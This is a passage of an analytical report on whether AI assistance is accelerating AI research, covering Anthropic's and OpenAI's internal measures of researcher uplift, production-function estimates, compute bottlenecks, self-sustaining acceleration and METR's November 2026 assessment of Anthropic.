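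In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest tests of skills that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pattern also appears in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

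So AI can now exercise good judgment within a project, at least where feedback is quick, but it is much less able to judge which project to take on. Companies may not even be using the judgment AI can supply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers work, sorted the output of their coding agents by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. An analyst dividing credit for past progress should count only the decisions AI actually made.

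### Anthropic's internal tests

In one of Anthropic's tests, each new model receives a training script for a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The result must still pass the original correctness checks, and the score is the average speed-up over the starting code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up.

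The 52-times speed-up shows that models have become far better at this kind of optimisation and that they beat people at it. It doesn't measure a gain in researchers' productivity or in the speed of Anthropic's real training runs. Anthropic notes that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that code for real training runs is different. The company gives no estimate of how long a person would take to reach 52 times, so the score can't be converted into hours saved.

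A second test comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

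Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people went wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than its researchers. The company also tried 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that half of a researcher's choices are detours and half are strong:

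0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 20% = 42%

The model would lose slightly more often than it won. For it to win half the time, about 68% of the researcher's choices would have to be detours, which seems high for researchers Anthropic chose to hire. However, real choices don't fall neatly into two groups, and a judge from the same family of models may favour suggestions that resemble its own. A model that is worse on average could still be a valuable adviser if the researcher can recognise when it is right.

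Anthropic's third measure is how often Claude Code succeeds in the everyday work of the company's staff. A copy of Claude sorts the sessions by difficulty and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, Claude took about two hours to find out why an upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Finding the cause would normally have taken a person two to three days.

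These tasks are more realistic than any benchmark, but they have no human baseline, and staff choose which ones to give the agent. Staff presumably avoid some tasks they expect it to fail. They may also give it harder tasks as they learn what it can do, so the success rate could understate its improvement.

Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on how to train a strong model well when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, and they designed every experiment. But they had 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, so the budgets were not equal, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to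 the larger models that Anthropic sells, which matters more for whether such work speeds up the next Claude.

### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI publishes similar figures for tasks its researchers give to agents. In its September report, an AI system classified each session as a success or a failure, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and recorded whether anyone had to step in. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably raises the success rate if failed sessions are more likely than successful ones to have unclear outcomes.

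The company updated its method for a second report in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Tasks | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
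| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

The rates for both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. At the rates in the last two rows, agents would complete 52% of a team's tasks if half were monitoring and half were model-serving code. If the share of monitoring rose to three-quarters, they would complete 65.5% without having improved. A shift like that might explain part of the rise since March, but only a very large one would explain all of it.

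In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours if the intern gets help, since that rate is for agents working without supervision. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

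### From a task score to researcher uplift

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 hours on ten two-hour tasks that resemble those in a benchmark, and the other 20 on everything else, such as deciding what to test and discussing results. A new agent scores 80% on the benchmark. If it could do 80% of her whole job, a week's work would take her 8 hours, making her five times as fast. The table removes the unrealistic assumptions behind this estimate one at a time.

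| Assumption | Hours she needs for her old week's work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does 80% of everything | 8 | 5.0 |
| It helps only with the ten tasks | 20 + 4 = 24 | 1.7 |
| It succeeds at 50% of her real tasks, not 80% | 20 + 10 = 30 | 1.3 |
| She also spends half an hour briefing it and checking the result on each task | 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 | 1.1 |

Work that the benchmark doesn't measure makes the biggest difference. Even a perfect agent that needed no checking would only double her speed, because half of her week would remain.

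The drop from 80% to 50% allows for the way evaluators select tasks. They need tasks with a clear goal and a score, and much of a researcher's work has neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that benchmark scores implied agents could handle far longer tasks than they manage in real work at AI companies. At 80% reliability, the predicted task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times what Google observed. Different definitions of success may explain some of that gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the further possibility that AI will keep improving at optimisation problems like those in AI research benchmarks without improving as much at broader work.

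Checking time can wipe out the gain altogether. Delegating a task saves time on average only if

chance of success × hours the task would take by hand > hours spent briefing and checking

For a three-hour task with OpenAI's 46% success rate, the left side of the formula is about 1.4 hours, so delegating saves time if briefing and checking take less than that. At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. A failure she doesn't notice does more harm than the formula accounts for, and work that looks plausible isn't always usable. In the NanoGPT runs, METR thought only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the standards of the contest's maintainer.

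A saturated benchmark is also a problem because agents with the same score can speed up research by different amounts. Suppose two later agents both score 98%, but one succeeds at half of the researcher's real tasks and the other at 80%. With the same checking time, the first gives her a speed-up of 1.1 and the second 1.4 (40 / 29).

The calculation leaves out some benefits too. An agent that fails alone may succeed after one hint, which still saves most of the work. Agents can also run while people do something else. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers can also use agents for jobs they would never have done by hand. Partly for this reason, when Epoch AI estimated how long contributions to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken without AI, it treated the estimates as only an upper bound on the time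 saved.

A 46% success rate is therefore compatible with an uplift of 1.1 or 2, depending on how much of the job the tasks cover and how long people spend on each. Harder tests would help with saturation, but they are expensive because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

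## Converting researcher uplift into faster progress

Researchers who work three times as fast don't make software progress three times as fast, because they still share a limited supply of chips. To estimate the actual effect, an analyst needs a production function, which is a formula for how much output a company gets from given amounts of its inputs. Kwa and Tadepalli both use one that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in the Redwood Research essay on Mythos Preview:

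software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would have been without the AI assistance. A value of 1 for experiment compute therefore means that the company has the chips it would have had anyway, including its usual yearly increase. The multiple for labour is the researcher uplift.

The exponents measure how strongly progress responds to each input. Adding 1% more labour makes software progress about 0.55% faster, and adding 1% more experiment compute makes it about 0.45% faster. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both makes it exactly twice as fast, because the exponents add up to 1.

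Greenblatt makes the weights on labour and compute add up to 1 because a company whose staff all worked X times as fast, with X times the experiment compute, should get through the same research X times as fast. Twice as many chips are not quite as good as chips that run twice as fast, since some experiments can't be split up, but he doubts this matters much. How to divide the total between labour and compute is a matter of judgment, and he also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

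### Working back from a doubled pace

The formula covers only software progress, not the gains from larger training runs. Because gains in effective compute multiply, they are easiest to count in doublings. If a company's effective compute doubles five times a year, with three doublings from software and two from training compute, software accounts for 60% of its rate of progress.

To go twice as fast, the company needs ten doublings a year. If training compute still supplies two, software has to supply eight instead of three:

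required software acceleration = 8 / 3 ≈ 2.67

With no extra experiment compute, all of this has to come from labour:

labour^0.55 = 2.67

labour = 2.67^(1/0.55) ≈ 6

So researchers need to be about six times as productive to make overall progress twice as fast. If w is software's share of the original pace and a is the exponent on labour, the general formula for a doubling is

required uplift = (1 + 1/w)^(1/a)

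The table gives the required uplift for other shares and for the three exponents that Greenblatt considers.

| Software's share of the original pace | Required software acceleration | Uplift if a = 0.7 | Uplift if a = 0.55 | Uplift if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 39 |
| 60% | 2.67 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 26 |
| 67% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |

The bottom row is for doubling software progress alone. Kwa uses it to estimate that doubling AI R&D requires an uplift of 3.5. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3, from the row above, is for doubling AI progress as a whole. The two estimates agree, but they can seem to conflict because they have different targets.

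Software's share can be estimated from growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The estimates they cite for software range from threefold a year for pre-training only to tenfold for training as a whole. If training compute grows 4.5-fold and software efficiency tenfold, software's share is 60%. If software efficiency grows only threefold, its share is 42%, and the required uplift rises from 6 to 9.

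The exponent matters more, and the evidence for it is weaker. It can be estimated from spending. If a company divides its research budget to get the most progress for its money, each input's exponent should equal its share of the budget, because otherwise the company could make more progress by moving money from one input to the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A labour exponent of one third would raise the required uplift to 19.

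That estimate is from 2024, though, and covers the cost of whole models, not just software research. Salaries also leave out what companies now pay to run AI agents, which do some of the same work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Budgets also reflect only what managers believe people and chips are worth, and those beliefs may be wrong.

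If AI was already making researchers 1.3 times as productive before the speed-up, as METR's survey suggests for March 2025, a sixfold improvement would make them nearly 8 times as productive as they would be without AI.

### Easy ideas run out sooner

So far the calculation covers only the moment when progress speeds up. Before AI helped much, companies had to hire more researchers and buy more chips every year to keep up a steady pace, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. A company that doubles its pace gets to the harder ideas sooner, while its hiring continues at the old rate. To hold the new pace without more chips, it needs AI assistance that keeps getting better.

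Cotra includes this effect in her estimate of the uplift behind the doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic. She starts by working out that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Then she assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, which makes both exponents 0.5, so labour has to rise by the square of the software acceleration:

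2² = 4 and 3² = 9

An uplift of 4 to 9 would have been enough to start the faster pace. Cotra thinks the company would need an uplift of about 10 after several months at that pace.

A simple model shows how fast the requirement could rise. Cunningham and colleagues assume, very roughly, that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. On that assumption, a company that has doubled its efficiency needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Let software progress become 2.5 times as fast, and keep Cotra's exponents. In four months at the old pace, efficiency would have grown 1.44-fold (3^(4/12)). At the new pace it grows 2.5-fold (3^(2.5 × 4/12)). The company is then 1.73 times as far along as it would have been, and finding improvements is 1.73 times as hard:

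research effort needed = 2.5 × 1.73 = 4.33 times the old path

labour uplift needed = 4.33² ≈ 19

| Months at the new pace | How far ahead of the old path | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.32× | 11 |
| 4 | 1.73× | 19 |
| 6 | 2.28× | 32 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore modest if ideas get harder this quickly, because the company would need more than 10 after only two months. If ideas get harder at half that rate, the company would need 11 after four months.

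In the model, the uplift has to triple every four months to maintain the doubled pace of progress. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported tripled from 4 to 12, but over about seven months. If those reports are roughly right, either ideas are running out more slowly than the model assumes, or extra experiment compute accounts for some of the progress.

The same effect makes one of Kwa's projections look too high. He calculates that if experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, AI R&D would be 5.1 times as fast (2 × 8^0.45). But he also says that compute is already tripling every year, which is ninefold growth in two years. At that rate, growth in compute multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year, and companies need much of that increase to maintain the same pace of progress as ideas get harder to find. His 5.1 is therefore safer to read as an increase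 in research effort than as a forecast of the pace of progress.

### How much uplift would double progress?

Anthropic gave a much higher figure in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through researcher uplift would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff had reported a median uplift of 4x, so about 40x would be needed.

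| Estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 5.3 | Labour exponent of 0.55, software two-thirds of progress, no allowance for harder ideas |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (as Greenblatt understands its model) | About 8 | A more detailed model of the same kind, with somewhat different constants |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, about 10 after several months | Labour and experiment compute equally important, easy ideas run out |
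| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40, if the observed uplift was 4 | Not published |

The first three estimates are close, given how uncertain the exponents are. Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make software progress 7.6 times as fast and overall progress 5.4 times as fast.

Anthropic could have arrived at 40 in several ways. With a labour exponent of 0.3 and software supplying half of progress, the formula requires an uplift of 39, so Anthropic may think chips matter far more than Greenblatt thinks they do. Or it may not have taken its survey literally. If the true uplift in April was near Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, ten times that would be about 16. Greenblatt also suggests that Anthropic may have meant progress would double when answers to this particular survey reached 40, regardless of what the answers measure. He wants the company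 to publish its model or let an outsider review it.

If a company's staff report an uplift of 12 and it thinks doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of 40, it can believe that a doubling is far off. By the other three estimates, the doubling may already have happened. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October, mostly because of AI, the April figure was probably too high.

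### When compute becomes the limit

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Research labour and experiment compute are partly substitutes and partly complements. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, but a good researcher can often learn as much from a smaller experiment, or skip one that was never going to work.

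Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula that covers the whole range. With L for labour, C for experiment compute and Greenblatt's exponents as the weights, it becomes

software progress = [0.55 × L^((s−1)/s) + 0.45 × C^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

As in Kwa's model of coding, s is the elasticity of substitution. Labour and compute are substitutes when s is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. As s approaches 1, the formula approaches Greenblatt's. The table holds experiment compute at 1 and shows the factor by which software progress speeds up.

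| Elasticity s | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 40 | Uplift needed for software to go 2.67 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

The answers are fairly similar at an uplift of 4 but differ by a factor of seven at an uplift of 40. A company could therefore go through the early stages of automating its research without learning whether a shortage of compute will stop it later.

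If s is 0.5, software progress can be at most 2.2 times as fast (1 / 0.45) without extra chips, even with infinitely fast researchers. For the company that gets 60% of its progress from software, overall progress could be at most 1.7 times as fast. So if AI labour alone had doubled a company's pace, we could rule out an elasticity that low. But we would need to know that experiment compute had stayed on its old path, which Tadepalli disputes in Anthropic's case.

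Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The estimate is difficult partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models a company deploys. If researchers can test ideas on small models, the same chips will support many more tests, but if they need tests at close to full size to trust the results, a company will run short of chips quickly.

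Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change. Twice the labour gives 1.46 times the progress if s is 1 and 1.38 times if s is 0.5, and managers could not judge so small a difference. Ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress if s is 1 and 2.0 times if s is 0.5, a difference large enough to discuss.

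Training compute can be a limit too. Some improvements help only large models, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of a company's algorithms and T is its training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could therefore produce many good ideas that a company can't use until it builds a bigger data centre. The real relationship is surely less strict. Companies may also have found so many improvements for large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for other kinds of improvement.

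### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

An AI-driven doubling could be followed by a tripling, or it could fade. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Each improvement in AI then has to increase research effort by more than enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Their condition is

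r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research: the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With both tripling every year, r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- c is the number of index points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate it at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores.

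With these values, e has to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided no uplift and that Opus 4.8 provides the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Uplift then grows by a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point, a gain of 9%, which is below 15%.

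This result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, experiments need chips as well as labour, so a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort less than fourfold. With Greenblatt's exponent, effort rises only 2.14-fold, and the gain per point drops to 5%. Second, if software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to 7%. A gain of 9% would then pass, but a gain of 5% would still fail.

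Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The staff reports since March don't clearly show such a rise. If labour uplift tripled in seven months, research effort rose 1.8-fold by Greenblatt's formula. At a doubled pace, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 16 points in that time, so the gain would be roughly 4% per point. This estimate is very crude because it combines two indexes with different scales and two surveys that may have asked different things. But even an uplift of 12 doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

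*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which means r is above 1. If AI could do all the research, better software would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, and progress would keep speeding up. The essay names the fixed supply of chips as one of two major obstacles.

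Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. An eightfold acceleration without extra chips would require a 44-fold labour uplift, according to Greenblatt's formula.

Full automation may also arrive unevenly. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when the other algorithms limit further progress. For example, two processes might each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI made one of them free, the total cost would halve and then stop falling until AI could improve the other. Some improvements also have a maximum size, as when a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

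The paper also lists obstacles outside the laboratory, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But acceleration can come from more than software. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models.

### Testing the sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the model from the Cunningham paper to conclude that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That is much more pessimistic than the paper's own comparison of 9% with 15%, but his range is reasonable for anyone who doubts the fourfold uplift. With a labour exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.4 by the time of Opus 4.8 puts the loop at a fifth of the required strength, and an uplift of 1.6 puts it at a tenth. Both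 uplifts are defensible for spring 2026. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the loop would need to be only about 2.4 to 4.8 times as strong.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's supporting arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

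Naam's last point has held up worst. He wrote in September, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against Naam, but a company may not notice a shortage of chips until its researchers are much faster than they are now. In the table of elasticities, the figures for an uplift of 4 are similar whether or not compute will become a hard limit.

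The argument about short tasks is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but people can still do the long-range planning while agents speed up the rest. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated and that each unit of it costs more. A company can speed up for years despite rising costs if its revenue grows fast enough. So Naam makes a good case that progress won't accelerate uncontrollably on its own, but a weak case that AI hasn't sped it up.

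The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI models will improve at AI research as they have at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and this autumn one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and that its results are easy to check. The comparison fits algorithm optimisation well, but it fits less well where a result takes weeks of computing to check, since a proof can be confirmed without a long experiment.

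The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that gains for individual researchers will add up to faster progress. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who use the same models tend to have the same ideas. In the production function, ten researchers testing the same idea would count as ten units of labour, even though the company has learned only one thing. He thinks it is too early to tell whether AI companies have this problem. He also expects people to remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is hard to specify well enough to hand over to AI.

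Even in a self-sustaining feedback loop, each cycle takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For capability to become infinite at a finite date, the time between AI generations would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. A company that needs a month to train and test each model can produce at most twelve generations a year, however much each one improves on the last.

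## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually can't complete these steps because companies keep their compute figures and unreleased models private. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to much of this material. METR's report, published on 5 November, is the fullest public attempt so far to work out how much one company has sped up and how much of that is due to AI. The report is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

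### What METR had to work with

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measurements from the stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of how a future model will score.

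This is roughly the material the five steps call for. Benchmark scores can show whether progress sped up, data on compute and headcount can help test other explanations, and the usage data and speed-up analyses are relevant to researcher uplift. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For those models, it had to rely largely on scores Anthropic supplied.

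METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR does not seem to have hoped for this result. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, whose production function the last section used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's interest is less clear. It was preparing to go public, and fast progress attracts investors, but its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

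Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is believable, because a list of what made Claude improve faster would be valuable to a competitor. But the same information is needed to attribute that progress to AI assistance or to human research.

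### How much the index sped up

In its public measurement, which uses the AECI, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise within one analysis, under which some speed-up looks secure. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the analysis itself, and its lower end is close to no speed-up. This second range isn't a confidence interval, and its extremes should get less weight than its middle because some of the alternative analyses will be much less sensible than others.

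Sources describe the comparison period differently. Cotra says it is the previous twelve months, and the Associated Press wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as "a year ago". Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both give the 19 months from March 2024, which is the safer description. The 1.9 figure therefore compares the past year with the average over those months, not with the pace in October 2025, when progress may already have been speeding up.

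### Why other companies' models lower the figure

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both explanations imply that Anthropic's models were better than their scores suggested, but they lead to different conclusions about the acceleration.

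A rough calculation shows why. On LessWrong, a reader who posts as dprkay gives the slope of METR's recent trend as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the old slope at about 15.3, which adds up to some 24 points over the 19 months (1.58 years). Suppose that the index scored Anthropic's models 4 points too low in October 2025, where the two lines meet, and has scored them correctly since:

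corrected early slope = (24 + 4) / 1.58 ≈ 17.7 points a year

corrected late slope = 29 − 4 = 25 points a year

slope ratio = 25 / 17.7 ≈ 1.4

An error of 4 points in the middle is enough to turn 1.9 into 1.4. It distorts both lines, making the early one too flat and the late one too steep.

The 1.9 would still be right for Anthropic if its models had instead always scored 4 points too low because the company tunes them less. Adding 4 points to every score would raise both lines without changing their slopes. The 1.4 would then be misleading, because rivals' tuning would have inflated the scores it relies on.

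On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The two indexes have different scales, so the match with the invented error is partly luck, but a gap of that size clearly could produce most of the difference between METR's two estimates. Alternatively, Opus 4.5 may really have been the weaker model, and Anthropic has since caught up. In that case, 1.9 is a fair measure for Anthropic and 1.4 for the leading edge of the field. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

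Outsiders could test which of the two readings is correct, because the models from both years are public. They would run models from late 2025 and late 2026 on new benchmarks that no developer had seen. If the Claude models from both years do better on these benchmarks than their index scores predict, the handicap is constant and the estimate of 1.9 is correct. If only the older Claude models do better than predicted, the true figure is closer to 1.4.

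### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had argued in the summer that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress went back to its old slope. With only public models, that story was still possible in the autumn. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend and came about halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. A line fitted through evenly spaced scores tilts when there's a jump in the middle, because the scores before the jump hold down one end and the scores after it lift the other. The tilt is 1.5 times the size of the jump, divided by the length of the period:

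extra slope = 1.5 × 5.8 / 1 year = 8.7 points a year

slope ratio = (15.3 + 8.7) / 15.3 ≈ 1.6

So a single jump, with no lasting change of pace, could give a ratio of 1.6 if METR fits its late line separately, as Anthropic does. The same jump gave 1.43 in the earlier illustration because drawing a line between only the first and last points hides this effect. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate before METR's, from Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, which is barely more than the jump would produce by itself.

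METR's chart adds several models that Anthropic had not released, and these raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, so the positions of the new points matter more. If progress had returned to its old slope, the later models' scores should run parallel to the old line, a few points above it. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, because the scores keep rising further above the old line.

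*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers a middle position. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, such as with only public models or only the Opus family. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic really has sped up, but a forecast should assume about 25 points a year (1.63 × 15.3) rather than 29, since the jump won't necessarily happen again.

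Two of the unreleased models also add little information about the trend beyond what the public models provide. They share dates with public models, so dprkay infers that they are other versions of the same underlying models. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

Another difficulty is that a public model is dated from its release, usually after some weeks of testing, whereas a company can date an unreleased model from the day it first works. If the date of METR's last point is six weeks earlier than a public release would have been, Anthropic appears to have made a year's gain in 46 weeks, and a true ratio of 1.7 would be measured as 1.9. An analyst who mixes the two kinds of model should date them all the same way, preferably from the end of training.

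### METR's own estimate of about two

METR reached its headline estimate through a separate judgment, not by rounding up the index result. It concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. METR calls the uncertainty high and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

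The staff reached their judgment of 2 after seeing the redacted evidence as well as the index. That could make it better than the index's figure of 1.9, because Anthropic's models are increasingly saturating the benchmarks the index depends on, and internal estimates of algorithmic progress don't have that problem. But readers can't trace how METR got to 2 from the rest of the evidence, as they can trace how it got to 1.9 from the benchmark scores. The two figures also don't independently confirm each other, since the index was part of the evidence for the judgment.

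"Well-specified" tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR says the link between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain. The report doesn't establish a doubling for messier work, such as running a project whose aims change along the way.

### The 80% guess

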